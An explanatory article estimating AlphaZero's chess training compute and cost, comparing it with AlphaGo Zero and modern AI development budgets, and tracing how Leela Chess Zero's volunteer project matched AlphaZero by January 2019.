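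The learner's total also helps clarify what hardware it used. Silver and colleagues reported 16 second-generation TPUs in *Science*, but it was unclear whether they meant single chips or boards of four. The learner had to do about 800 trillion operations a second to finish in nine hours. A board's peak is 180 trillion, or 45 trillion per chip, so 16 chips could reach only 720 trillion. Sixteen boards would have needed only 28% of their peak, so the TPUs must have been boards unless another of the published figures is wrong.

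This fits the idea that the preprint's 64 TPUs were the same hardware, counted as chips, but doesn't prove it, because 64 boards could also have done the work at about 7% of their peak.

### How far off could the total be?

The largest uncertainty is how many of the 800 simulations needed a new evaluation. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the search tree below that move and reused it in the next search. Silver and colleagues write in the preprint that AlphaZero used the same search as AlphaGo Zero unless otherwise stated, so it may have done this too. If it ran 800 new simulations on top of the old tree, the total doesn't change. If the 800 included visits left over from the previous search, it needed fewer evaluations, possibly far fewer when it had already explored the chosen move heavily.

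AlphaZero's speed in the 2017 match agrees with the 20,000 evaluations a second per chip assumed here, which is some evidence against a large saving. This isn't conclusive, since DeepMind may have counted positions the same way in both cases.

Simulations that reach a checkmate or a draw don't need the network either. They matter mostly near the end of a game, when many lines of play finish quickly. DeepMind didn't publish how common they were, but they can only lower the total.

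The *Science* paper gives a lower match speed for AlphaZero, 60,000 positions a second. If the training chips also ran at that rate, the self-play total would be 7.3 × 10²¹ instead of 9.7 × 10²¹. The 44 million games would then average 69 plies, which is possible. But Yamashita compared the two papers' training tables and found the chess figures unchanged, so the 40 milliseconds still applied in 2018. The lower speed probably applied only to the matches, in which AlphaZero also used different time limits.

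A run of "about" nine hours could have been half an hour longer or shorter, which would change the total by 6%. The total would also be lower if the chips sat idle for part of the run, although the number of games played limits how much idle time is plausible.

A low estimate is about 5 × 10²¹ operations, half the main estimate, if the chips ran at the slower match speed and a third of the remaining simulations needed no evaluation. Each chip would then have run at a third of its peak speed, the share OpenAI assumed for GPUs. A high estimate, based on the chips' peak speed, is 1.5 × 10²², and AlphaZero couldn't have gone much beyond that on the hardware DeepMind reported. The range is about 60 to 170 petaflop/s-days.

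This estimate is fairly precise by the standards of the field. OpenAI aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, and Epoch AI's most confident category allows an error of up to a factor of three in either direction.

The range doesn't account for differences in what counts as an operation. First-generation TPUs did their matrix arithmetic on integers, so strictly speaking, self-play involved hardly any floating-point operations, and the learner did nearly all of them. Epoch AI counts integer operations where a model used them and doesn't adjust for precision. This keeps the counting simple, but 8-bit operations use much less energy. According to Jouppi and colleagues, an 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one, and an 8-bit addition a thirteenth. On hardware of that generation, the same 10²² operations at higher precision would have needed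 more chips or more time.

### The first four hours, and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after about 4.3 × 10²¹ operations, or 50 petaflop/s-days. This assumes that the self-play chips worked at a steady rate, so four of the nine hours account for four-ninths of the total. Scaling by training steps instead (300,000 out of 700,000) gives 4.2 × 10²¹. The percentage uncertainty is the same as for the full run, so the plausible range is roughly 2 × 10²¹ to 7 × 10²¹.

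The best-known published estimate for a related system is OpenAI's for AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI wrote in 2018 that training compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero. It estimated that training AlexNet took 0.0054 or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, depending on the method, which implies 1,620 to 1,740 for AlphaGo Zero. The chess run took about a fifteenth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

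OpenAI didn't say in the text whether its figure was for AlphaGo Zero's three-day run or its 40-day run, which took 3.1 million steps and used a network about twice as deep. A rough version of the chess calculation can show which run it meant. The preprint's figures for AlphaZero in Go imply about 146 plies per game. If AlphaGo Zero's games were equally long, its three-day run took about 215 petaflop/s-days of self-play. Scaling up for the extra steps and the deeper network gives about 1,950 petaflop/s-days for the 40-day run. OpenAI's figure differs from that estimate by less than a fifth, so it is clearly for the longer run. The close agreement is partly luck, because the game length and the number of games in the 40-day run are both assumptions.

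| Run | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess, first four hours | 4.3 × 10²¹ | 50 |
| AlphaZero, chess, full run | 9.7 × 10²¹ | 112 |
| AlphaGo Zero, three days | 1.9 × 10²² | 215 |
| AlphaZero, Go, 34 hours (2017 preprint) | 4.0 × 10²² | 460 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1,950 |
| AlphaGo Zero, implied by OpenAI | 1.4–1.5 × 10²³ | 1,620–1,740 |

AlphaGo Zero's three-day run lasted eight times as long as AlphaZero's chess run but took only about twice as many operations. AlphaZero's 34-hour Go run took about twice as many operations as AlphaGo Zero's run, in less than half the time.

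Chess needed less computation than Go, mainly because its board is smaller. One evaluation takes less than a fifth of the arithmetic needed for Go. The chess run was still very large for 2017. Among the other systems for which OpenAI published its calculations, the largest was Google's neural translation system, at about 79 petaflop/s-days, and most needed less than one.

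## What did the training cost, and what does the cost of one run leave out?

Renting enough hardware for AlphaZero's nine-hour chess run would have cost roughly $100,000 to $300,000 at early-2018 prices. Google owned its chips, so it probably paid far less, and the electricity came to a few hundred dollars. These figures cover only the training run that produced the finished program. They leave out the computing used during development, including earlier experiments, tuning, failed runs and repeats.

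The much larger figure of $35 million that often comes up in discussions of AlphaZero's cost is an estimate for AlphaGo Zero, the earlier Go program.

### The $35 million estimate

The estimate comes from Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind hadn't said how many chips generated AlphaGo Zero's self-play games, so Huang worked backwards from the number of games. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games, at about 0.4 seconds a move. Huang assumed that games averaged 211 moves and that a machine with four TPUs played each one:

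4.9 million games × 211 moves × 0.4 seconds = 414 million machine-seconds

Completing the run in three days takes 1,595 machines, or 6,380 TPUs. At Google's rental price of $6.50 per TPU per hour, it would have cost about $3 million.

AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run produced 29 million games with a network about twice as deep. Huang assumed each move took twice as long and estimated the cost at $35.4 million. Huang's introduction gives $35 million as the cost of replicating the experiments in the AlphaGo Zero paper, but the calculation covers only the 40-day run. The two runs together come to $38.3 million.

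AlphaZero probably used one TPU per self-play game, based on its published figures for Go, although AlphaGo Zero used a four-TPU machine in matches. At 200 milliseconds a move, 5,000 TPUs playing separate games would have averaged 146 plies per game. If four TPUs had shared each game, the average would have been 36 plies, which is far too short for Go.

AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 a second. AlphaZero reached the same speed on one chip with the same network design. If AlphaGo Zero also used one chip per game, Huang's method gives about 1,600 TPUs, and the cost falls to about $750,000 for the three-day run and $8.8 million for the 40-day run.

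### What $6.50 an hour paid for

AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* quotes Google's February 2018 announcement, which priced each "Cloud TPU" at $6.50 an hour. The device had four chips, and Data Center Dynamics identified it as the second generation.

AlphaZero's self-play, which accounted for nearly all the computation, ran on first-generation TPUs. These chips had no rental price because Google had kept its TPUs for internal use until that February, according to TOP500, a site that covers supercomputing.

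If the $6.50 hourly price covers one chip, a simple estimate for the chess run is 45,000 chip-hours × $6.50, or about $290,000. If it covers four chips, the estimate falls to about $73,000. By the time AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, four hours in, the cost would have been $130,000 or $32,500, respectively.

The lower figure is too low for anyone who had to rent the hardware, because a second-generation chip had only about half the peak speed of a first-generation one. On the central estimate of 9.7 × 10²¹ operations, self-play would have taken about 15,000 device-hours and cost $97,000 even if the device ran at its peak of 180 trillion operations a second. At a third of that speed, it would have cost about $290,000, which happens to match the higher figure.

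Rental prices for graphics chips provide another check on the cost. TOP500 reported that Google rented out Nvidia's V100 for $2.48 an hour. The V100 is the data-centre counterpart of the Titan V, which DeepMind considered roughly as fast as a first-generation TPU at running a network. Renting a V100 in place of each TPU would have cost about $112,000.

| Way of pricing chess self-play | Hours billed | Cost |
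|---|---|---|
| $6.50 for every four first-generation chips | 11,250 | $73,000 |
| Second-generation devices at peak speed | 15,000 | $97,000 |
| One V100 in place of each TPU | 45,000 | $112,000 |
| Second-generation devices at a third of peak | 45,000 | $290,000 |
| $6.50 for every first-generation chip | 45,000 | $290,000 |

The learner is easier to price because it ran on second-generation TPUs. It used 16 devices for nine hours, or 144 device-hours, which would have cost $936.

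Few customers could have repeated the training in nine hours at any of these prices. Google said its devices were available "in limited quantities", and a customer would have needed 5,000 of them, running at a third of their peak speed, to finish in that time. With 100 devices, the same training would have taken about 19 days.

### Why the chess run cost so much less

Huang's figure for the 40-day Go run is about 120 times the higher figure for chess. His assumptions account for a factor of nearly six, because he used four chips per game and longer games than AlphaZero's figures imply. At one chip and 146 plies per game, the 40-day run took about 940,000 chip-hours, 21 times as many as the chess run.

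The remaining gap exists mainly because AlphaGo Zero trained for much longer. In a footnote to the preprint, Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero was "ultimately trained for 100 times this length of time" and that they had not reproduced that effort. "This length" seems to mean the eight hours AlphaZero took to overtake AlphaGo Lee at Go, since AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of training were 120 times as long. Those 40 days were also 107 times as long as the full chess run. The difference in chip-hours is smaller because AlphaGo Zero seems to have used only about 1,000 chips at a time.

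AlphaGo Zero played fewer games in 40 days than AlphaZero played in nine hours of chess, but each game took far more operations. Its games were about 1.6 times as long, and it ran twice as many simulations per move. Each network evaluation also took about 11 times as many operations, because the board was larger and the network deeper. In total, the 40-day run took about 23 times as many operations as the chess run.

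That makes about 2,600 petaflop/s-days, compared with the earlier rough estimate of 1,950. The new estimate is probably better because it uses the actual number of games, although it is further from OpenAI's figure. Renting second-generation devices to do 2,600 petaflop/s-days of computing at a third of their peak speed would have cost about $7 million.

### Electricity

Jouppi and colleagues measured the power of a first-generation TPU while it ran a network that was almost certainly AlphaGo's. At full load, the chip drew 40 watts, or 118 watts including its share of the host server's power. Over 45,000 chip-hours, the chips alone would have used 1,800 kilowatt-hours, or 5,300 with the servers. All 5,000 chips and their servers would have drawn about 590 kilowatts.

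Their general figure for a busy four-chip server is lower, at 384 watts, or 96 watts per chip, which would put the run at 4,300 kilowatt-hours. The AlphaGo measurement is the better match for AlphaZero because that network put more load on the host. Using the server's maximum rated power of 861 watts would give 9,700 kilowatt-hours, nearly twice the estimate based on the AlphaGo measurement.

Cooling and power distribution might add 10–20%. The learner would add less than 300 kilowatt-hours, even if each of its 16 devices, together with its host, drew 2 kilowatts. The whole run therefore took about 6,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost $600 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

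The extra electricity may have been less than this if the machines were already on. Jouppi and colleagues found that a four-TPU server drew 290 watts when idle, about three-quarters of its power when busy, so running AlphaZero on idle servers would have added only about 1,100 kilowatt-hours.

### What Google probably paid

Jouppi and colleagues write that they can't publish hardware prices "for business reasons", so any estimate of Google's cost depends on assumptions. A common approach is to spread the purchase price over the hardware's working life, which AI Impacts usually assumes is three years, or about 26,000 hours. On that basis, each $1,000 that Google paid per chip, including the chip's share of a server, adds about $1,700 to the cost of the chess run.

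The hardware would have cost about $7,000 for the run at an assumed $4,000 per chip, or about $17,000 at $10,000 per chip. Both figures would be higher if the machines were little used over their lifetime. Including electricity, buildings and maintenance, Google's cost was probably between several thousand dollars and a few tens of thousands. Huang likewise suspected that the rental price included "a healthy amount of margin".

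Buying the machines would have cost far more than renting them. At $4,000 to $10,000 per chip, including servers, 5,000 chips would cost $20 million to $50 million. Google could spread that cost over years of other work, such as search and translation, and AlphaZero's chess run used the machines for only nine hours.

The cost to Google also depends on what the chips would otherwise have done. If they would have been idle, the run cost little more than the extra electricity, but if it displaced other work, Google gave up the value of that work. Jouppi and colleagues recall that before the TPU, Google put off building special chips partly because a few applications could run "virtually for free" on spare capacity in its data centres. DeepMind hasn't said whether AlphaZero used spare capacity.

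Salaries could easily have exceeded the computing bill. The preprint has 13 authors. If they had all worked on it full-time, at an assumed $200,000 a year each, six weeks of their time would have cost as much as the higher rental estimate.

### What the nine hours leave out

DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, and the chess run was the smallest of the published runs.

| Published run | Self-play chip-hours | At $6.50 per chip | At $6.50 per four chips |
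|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, 9 hours | 45,000 | $290,000 | $73,000 |
| Shogi, 12 hours | 60,000 | $390,000 | $98,000 |
| Go, 34 hours (preprint) | 170,000 | $1.1 million | $280,000 |
| Go, 13 days (*Science*) | 1.56 million | $10.1 million | $2.5 million |

Chess took 16% of the chip-hours in the preprint's three runs, but only 2.5% once the later Go run is included. That Go run probably used more chip time than AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. The shogi and Go runs weren't needed to train a chess program, but they supported DeepMind's larger claim that a single method could master all three games.

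Silver and colleagues also repeated the training to check that the result was reliable, but the main text of the *Science* paper doesn't give the number or length of those runs. Each full repeat of the chess run would have added 45,000 chip-hours.

AlphaZero's chess run benefited from tuning already done for the Go program AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had tuned that program's search settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next settings to test. Silver and colleagues reused those settings for AlphaZero, changing only the amount of randomness added to the search to suit each game. DeepMind didn't publish how much computing the tuning took. The amount may have been modest, since search settings can be tested in matches with a network that has already been trained.

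DeepMind also tried alternatives that don't appear in the totals. AlphaZero represents chess moves as a stack of grids, and Silver and colleagues also tested a plain list of moves for both chess and shogi. The "final result was almost identical", they wrote, though training was slightly slower. This comparison suggests that they trained at least one more network for each game, possibly at full scale. They add that the program "worked robustly" with many reasonable ways of representing the board and moves, which implies that they ran further experiments.

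Testing the finished program also took a lot of computing. In the *Science* match, each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds a move. If AlphaZero used its three hours in all 1,000 games, its four TPUs ran for a total of 12,000 chip-hours, more than a quarter of the chess training run. Silver and colleagues also played several other matches, including some against a newer Stockfish and some from preset openings.

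The preprint's main match used much less computing. AlphaZero's ten published wins averaged 78 moves, so 100 games of that length, at a minute a move, would have taken about 500 chip-hours. Silver and colleagues also played 100 games from each of 12 popular openings, which would have added about 6,000 chip-hours at the same speed.

Failed and abandoned experiments are harder to trace because researchers seldom publish them, and DeepMind gave no total for AlphaZero. The known additional computing shows that development and testing could easily have exceeded 45,000 chip-hours, but it isn't enough to calculate exactly how much they used.

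### A project that counted its exploration

One academic project worked out what it would cost to search for a good design. *The Cost of Reinforcement Learning for Game Engines* (de Goede, Kampert and Varbanescu, 2022) describes AZ-Hive, a program that uses AlphaZero's method to play the game Hive. Hive has hexagonal tiles and no board, so there is no obvious way to present a position to a neural network.

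One paper compared ten designs, combining five ways of representing the position with two ways of representing moves. Each design was trained five times, for up to four hours each time, on a computer with one graphics card, so the comparison took up to 200 hours of computer time. A report of only one four-hour run would have left out up to 98% of that time.

The best choices also depended on one another. The original board representation had the highest win rate with one way of encoding moves, but with the other it showed no notable improvement and a hybrid representation did best. Researchers who tune such choices one at a time can miss a good combination, and the number of training runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. DeepMind seems to have had an easier time with chess, since AlphaZero learned well with many representations.

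de Goede and colleagues measured the energy used by the processor and graphics card over ten rounds of training, then fitted a curve to estimate a 20-round run. The result was 6.6 million joules, or 1.8 kilowatt-hours. AlphaZero's chess self-play used nearly 3,000 times as much, although the AZ-Hive figure leaves out the rest of the computer.

They then estimated what a full search would require, with 120 designs, 27 combinations of other settings and 100 training runs for each. Those 324,000 runs would take 381 years on one of their computers and use about 603 megawatt-hours, more than 100 times the electricity of AlphaZero's chess self-play. The energy figure may be too low because it is roughly the energy of one typical run multiplied by 324,000 and, unlike the time estimate, doesn't allow for some settings taking longer.

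The projection is a worst case, because researchers would normally abandon weak designs early, test ideas on smaller networks and use far fewer than 100 repeats. de Goede and colleagues argue that AlphaZero's method gives no rules for telling good designs from bad ones in advance, but a team still wouldn't have to finish every run. Their measured comparison of ten designs is better evidence of what exploration requires in practice.

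After 24 hours of training, the Hive program in that comparison had gained 359 Elo points over its untrained version but still finished below two traditional Hive programs in a tournament. The cost of a successful project's final run is a poor guide to what a new project will cost, because the new project may not succeed.

AlphaZero played its matches on a single machine with four TPUs, which de Goede and colleagues mistakenly describe as the machine it trained on. With only four TPUs for self-play, the chess run would have taken about 15 months.

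### Development costs at large AI companies

Modern AI companies also spend much more on computing than their final training runs cost. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for work such as basic research, generating synthetic data and experiments on how models improve with size.

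These are outside estimates. Epoch AI took OpenAI's total spending from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs from the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025. The spending total doesn't cover exactly the same period, and it includes research for later models and for projects that never led to a release. The 10% therefore describes one company's research programme over a year, and it doesn't justify multiplying AlphaZero's cost by ten.

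The breakdown also counts synthetic data generation as research rather than as part of the final run. AlphaZero generated all its training data through self-play, so the same rule would leave only the learner, which would have cost less than $1,000 to rent. Any comparison between AlphaZero and a language model has to treat data generation the same way for both.

Computing for research is only part of a company's costs. Epoch AI used reporting by The Information to estimate that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. The rest included staff and computing to serve customers.

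In a December 2024 technical report, the Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of training its language model DeepSeek-V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek stated that this figure for the final run excluded earlier research and smaller experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data, but commentators often quoted it as the cost of developing the model.

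Some responses overstated the cost instead. *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* (2025), a blog post, links to an article by Anton Shilov about reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia GPUs and had spent $1.6 billion on hardware. Even if those reports are right, hardware lasts for years and serves many projects. Charging all $1.6 billion to DeepSeek-V3 would overstate that model's cost, just as charging the full purchase price of 5,000 TPUs to AlphaZero's nine hours would overstate the cost of that run.

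### Is it fair to quote the final run alone?

A cost figure for the final training run is useful because outsiders can often calculate it. AlphaZero's comes from the published number of chips and hours, and can be checked against the operation count. Companies usually keep their development compute secret, and may not have recorded every experiment themselves. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) could compare 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 because it counted only their final runs. It found that costs had roughly tripled each year, but warned that individual estimates could be several times too high or too low.

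Counting the cost of development also requires some arbitrary choices. AlphaGo Zero's search tuning helped AlphaZero with chess, shogi and Go, and later programs benefited from it too, so it isn't clear how much of its cost to assign to chess. Two careful people could divide the cost differently and reach very different totals, but their figures for the nine-hour run should be fairly close.

A figure for the final training run leaves out the computing used to tune the method beforehand. A team that searches extensively for good settings may then need only a short final run, while a team that skips the search may need a long one. Counting only the final run makes the first team look more efficient, even if it used more computing overall. It also gives companies a reason to shift work from the final run to the uncounted tuning.

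The missing costs matter most when someone uses the figure to judge who can make such discoveries. A university with $300,000 for computing in 2018 could perhaps have paid for AlphaZero's chess run, but it would have needed to know already what to run. DeepMind had Google's chips, the AlphaGo Zero settings and enough capacity to repeat its experiments.

The cost of the final run is a better guide to the cost of copying a published method than to the cost of developing it. Epoch AI argues that if today's companies spend mostly on exploration, a competitor who learns what works can repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost. But copying still involves some development. Facebook's researchers had DeepMind's papers when they rebuilt the method for Go, and they still replaced their first version of the training system with a faster one.

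## How long did Leela Chess Zero's volunteers take to match AlphaZero?

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) took about a year to match AlphaZero. Gary Linscott announced the project on 9 January 2018, and in January 2019 one of its networks beat Stockfish 8 by about as much as AlphaZero had. The training run behind that network had been going for roughly four months. By then the volunteers had played between 120 and 220 million games across all training runs, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million.

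Leela Chess Zero most likely matched AlphaZero in January 2019. The date is uncertain because DeepMind never made AlphaZero available to play, so outsiders could compare the two programs only through their results against Stockfish.

### How the project began

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not the program or its weights. Anyone who wanted a similar engine had to write one and then generate millions of games to train it.

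Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian programmer who had written the chess engine Sjeng, estimated that his own powerful computer would need about 1,700 years to play the games, according to a call for volunteers that Leela Chess Zero posted in October 2018. His estimate was probably for AlphaGo Zero, which took far more computing than AlphaZero's chess run. The post presents it as a reaction to AlphaZero, but Pascutto released his Go program, Leela Zero, on 25 October 2017, six weeks before the AlphaZero preprint. To shorten the time needed, Leela Zero shared the games among volunteers' computers.

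Linscott was a Stockfish developer who had built Fishtest, the system Stockfish's volunteers use to test changes. He told ChessBase (2018) that he had wanted to learn about reinforcement learning and had first written a small version of AlphaZero in Python with a colleague. It couldn't generate nearly enough games. A user called benediamond then started adding chess to Leela Zero, but the prototype didn't work. Linscott finished it, wrote the software to distribute the games, and announced the result on TalkChess, a forum for chess programmers.

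### What the volunteers' machines did

The project divided the work as DeepMind had. Volunteers' machines played the self-play games, which DeepMind had generated on 5,000 TPUs, and a central server trained the network.

Volunteers installed a client program that downloaded the latest network, played games against itself and uploaded them, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* explains. Once enough games had arrived, the server used them to adjust the weights and sent out a new network. Volunteers often said they were "training" Leela, but Leela Chess Zero's wiki points out that their machines only produced the data for the training, which happened on the server.

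The project could continue when individual volunteers left, but a problem with the central training or the main server stopped everyone. When the developers restarted training in August 2018, the first networks behaved strangely, and the person who ran the training had a personal emergency that same day. The volunteers' clients generated no training games for more than a day. The main server was also down in June 2019, and the project had to rent a temporary cloud server.

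### The training runs

Lc0 went through several runs, most of which started again from scratch. The table gives network sizes as blocks × filters (AlphaZero's was 19 × 256). The ratings come from different lists and hardware, so small differences between them mean little.

| Run | Dates | Network | Games | Strength (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First main run | January to about June 2018 | grew from 6 × 64 to 15 × 192 | 8.2 million by late April | 2,600–2,800 in April |
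| test10 | about late June to 30 August 2018 | 20 × 256 | perhaps 30–45 million | about 3,490 |
| test20 | 30 August to 16 November 2018 | probably 20 × 256 | 13 million by 10 September | about 2,890 on 12 September |
| test30 | September 2018 to early 2019 | 20 × 256 | over 40 million by 19 December | 3,400–3,500 |
| test40 | 8 January to 26 July 2019 | 20 × 256, improved design | no published count found | beat Stockfish in May 2019 |

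The first run used small networks, which play faster games and show progress sooner but stop improving earlier. In April 2018, Linscott told ChessBase that the network was still much smaller than DeepMind's and that the project had found significant bugs in its training. Lc0 entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) that month and finished last in the lowest division, with one win and two draws in 28 games.

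Test10 was the first major run with a network of about AlphaZero's size. Its networks were numbered from 10,000, and it produced about four a day at first. yanquis1972 (2018), in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, quotes a rating of about 2,800 for networks numbered around 10,060 on 11 July, so the run had probably been going for two weeks by then.

Test10 improved quickly and then levelled off. In *How to follow test20 experiment*, ovi... (2018), a follower of the project, plotted the run's record ratings against the learning rate. The record was 2,866 at the first learning rate, and three successive tenfold cuts to the rate raised it to 3,250, 3,420 and 3,488.

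In *Test10 learning rate has been lowered* (2018), the developer crem announced the last of these cuts and a plan to start again. The network had been playing without a count of the moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters because a player can claim a draw after 50. Training restarted on 30 August. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018), test10 had "reached its limit" and the volunteers had voted to reset as soon as possible.

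Test20 fixed that bug and several others, but it also changed a search setting called cpuct, which controls how readily the program explores moves it has searched little. DeepMind hadn't published AlphaZero's value, so the developers used 5, the value from AlphaGo. They expected test20 to overtake test10 in six or seven weeks. After 12 million games, test20's rating was about 2,500, compared with about 3,100 for test10 at the same stage. Cutting the learning rate raised test20's rating by several hundred points, but it never caught up, and the developers suspended it on 16 November.

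Test30 started as a side experiment in September and became the main run when test20 stopped. It also used a cpuct of 5, with an adjustment meant to offset the harm. In December, DeepMind's *Science* paper revealed AlphaZero's value, about 2.4, and other missing settings, which the developers spent the next week and a half testing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* says that by then the engine had made no progress for "almost six months". That seems too long, since test10 had ended less than four months earlier, but test10's best network was still the one playing in tournaments. Cutting test30's learning rate on 19 December produced a replacement.

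Lc0's own rating graph was a poor measure of its strength. The graph rated each network mainly against its predecessors, and the small gains added up to greatly inflated ratings. Test30 passed 11,000 on this scale, while Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019) puts Test30's real strength at 3,400–3,500.

Test40 combined what the developers had learned from test30 with a better network design, which they had first tried on a small network. They started it on 8 January 2019. Leela Chess Zero's *What's going on with training!* (2019) gives mid-February instead, but the January report is more reliable because it came out at the time and already describes a learning-rate cut on 27 January. Test40 ended in July, when the project moved on to test60 and a larger network of 24 blocks and 320 filters, as crem announced in *End of era* (2019).

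### Who supplied the computing?

In October 2018, Lc0 had about 150 contributors, down from 500 or 600 at its busiest. They generated around 600,000 games a day, an average of 4,000 each. One V100 data-centre chip generated about 15,000 a day, so the contributors' combined output equalled that of about 40 V100s.

Two donors had sometimes produced more games than all the other volunteers combined. The October post names them as Sergio Vieri and VPrelovac, and reports that they had used as many as 100 V100s and added one or two million games a day. That is consistent with the output of 100 V100s, which would be about 1.5 million games a day. If everyone else was making 600,000, the two supplied between 60% and 80% of the daily total.

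Both were absent by October, which shows in the game counts. Test20 played about 12 million games in roughly its first ten days, or around 1.2 million a day, twice the October rate. A TalkChess post from July had also mentioned a donor whose hardware was expected to add 600,000 games a day, as many as the whole project played per day in October.

Other large contributors appeared. The January 2019 report lists the five biggest for the month, who made 25.2 million games between them. One, known as Nipsuli, made 13.65 million. At that pace, a single contributor would have matched AlphaZero's 44 million games in a little over three months. (Some of the January games may have used small networks, which are several times faster to run.)

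Some of the smaller contributors were using data-centre chips too. The October post explained how to claim $300 of free credit from Google's cloud service and spend it on a V100 for about 21 days, which would produce 315,000 games. It would take 140 of these free trials to reach 44 million games. Google's Colab service also offered free use of an older chip, which could produce about 1,000 games a day.

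Volunteers' home computers supplied only part of the project's computing power. Hundreds of people contributed, and the post encouraged even those whose machines could manage only 100 games a day. But it would take 15,000 such machines to match the two donors' combined 1.5 million games a day. The project's speed depended heavily on whether a handful of people with access to data-centre hardware were taking part that month.

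### When did Lc0 reach AlphaZero's level?

The best early test came in January 2019, when TCEC's organisers set up a 100-game match between Lc0's network 32585, from test30, and Stockfish 8, the version AlphaZero had beaten. Haworth and Hernandez (2019), in *TCEC14*, call it a "simulation" of AlphaZero's match. Lc0 won 24 games, drew 71 and lost 5.

DeepMind had published several results against Stockfish 8. The one most like TCEC's match used TCEC openings instead of starting every game from the normal position, and Laskos (2018) gives its score in *Alphazero news*.

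| Match against Stockfish 8 | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 2017 preprint | 28 | 72 | 0 | 64.0% | 100 |
| AlphaZero, 1,000 games, *Science* | 155 | 839 | 6 | 57.5% | 52 |
| AlphaZero, TCEC openings | 17 | 75 | 8 | 54.5% | 31 |
| Lc0 network 32585, January 2019 | 24 | 71 | 5 | 59.5% | 67 |

Lc0's supporters immediately argued over this result. Jon Mike (2019), in *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?*, thought it showed "A0 level or better". Alexey Eromenko replied that Lc0 was far below AlphaZero's level, because Lc0 had lost five games while AlphaZero had played 100 against Stockfish 8 without losing. Dietrich Kappe answered that AlphaZero had also lost games once DeepMind changed the conditions, and that Lc0 had run at half strength for the first six games. Lc0 scored 60.1% in the remaining games.

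Kappe was right about the losses but cited the wrong match. He thought the 1,000 games had used preset openings, but chess24 reports that they began from the normal starting position. The match with TCEC openings is a better answer to Eromenko. Preset openings are often slightly unbalanced, which leads to more wins for both sides, and AlphaZero lost eight of the 100 games in that match.

Even so, the match doesn't prove that Lc0 was stronger than AlphaZero. Lc0 scored five percentage points higher than AlphaZero did with TCEC openings, but with 100 games in each match, the margin of error on that difference is about seven points either way. The conditions also differed, as the TCEC games were much shorter and Stockfish had 12 threads, compared with 44 processor cores in DeepMind's match. TCEC's server had two consumer graphics cards for engines like Lc0, while AlphaZero had four TPUs. Both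 sides therefore had less computing than in DeepMind's matches, and it isn't clear which this hurt more.

Lc0's results against newer versions of Stockfish allow an indirect comparison with AlphaZero. In late December, Weidner (2018) found in *Tests of multiple 32xxx networks against SF 10 at 15min+3s* that Stockfish 10 had scored 58.5% against a group of test30 networks after 53 games. In the TCEC final in February 2019, a later test30 network lost to a development version of Stockfish by just 50.5 to 49.5. Laskos had guessed that Stockfish 10 would lead Stockfish 8 by about 60 Elo points in a match like DeepMind's. If so, an engine that almost tied with the newest Stockfish was about 57 points ahead of Stockfish 8, close to AlphaZero's lead of 52. Laskos called his figure "my fiction", though, so the comparison is only rough.

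The evidence was much stronger by May 2019, when Lc0 won the next TCEC final against Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5. This Stockfish was more than a year newer than the latest version in DeepMind's published matches. But the winning network relied on more than self-play. One of the developers' collaborators had further trained a test40 network, using tables of perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces to correct the results of its training games.

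Haque, Wei and Müller give a later date in *On the Road to Perfection?* (2022), an academic study of Lc0's endgame play. They write that Lc0 surpassed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020, but they couldn't have tested the two programs against each other. They cite only Lc0's own wiki, whose introduction to the engine makes the claim without citing a match. By 2020 the project was also training test60, whose network is larger than AlphaZero's (the sizes are in Chess for All Ages' *Leela Evolution* (2020)) and takes nearly twice as much arithmetic per position. It's safe to say that Lc0 was stronger than AlphaZero by 2020, but it drew level before then.

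Lc0 had probably caught up with Stockfish 8 some months before it caught up with AlphaZero. In December 2018, Laskos's *Smallnet (128x10) run1 progresses remarkably well* rated a small Lc0 network at about 3,400. The network scored 37% against Stockfish 8, which puts Stockfish at about 3,490. Test10 had finished at 3,488 in August, nearly eight months after Linscott's announcement, and this is the nearest equivalent to AlphaZero's four-hour mark. The two ratings come from different tests, so they support only the conclusion that Test10 and Stockfish 8 were about level.

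### How many games and how much GPU time?

The run that produced network 32585, test30, took about 50 to 70 million games. According to Laskos, it had played more than 40 million by 19 December, including almost 25 million over its latest 900 networks, or about 28,000 per network. At that rate, the roughly 450 networks it made between then and 32585 add about 13 million games, for a total of at least 53 million. Applying the same average to all 2,585 networks gives 72 million.

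That is somewhat more than AlphaZero's 44 million. The project's total up to that point is much larger because it also includes test10, the failed test20 and a series of small experiments. No complete count for January 2019 is available, but the daily rates allow a rough estimate. In the roughly 190 days from the beginning of July 2018 to early January 2019, the volunteers would have played 114 million games at 600,000 a day, or 190 million at a million a day. The earlier runs add perhaps 10 to 25 million, based on the 8.2 million that Linscott reported in April. This gives the range of 120 to 220 million.

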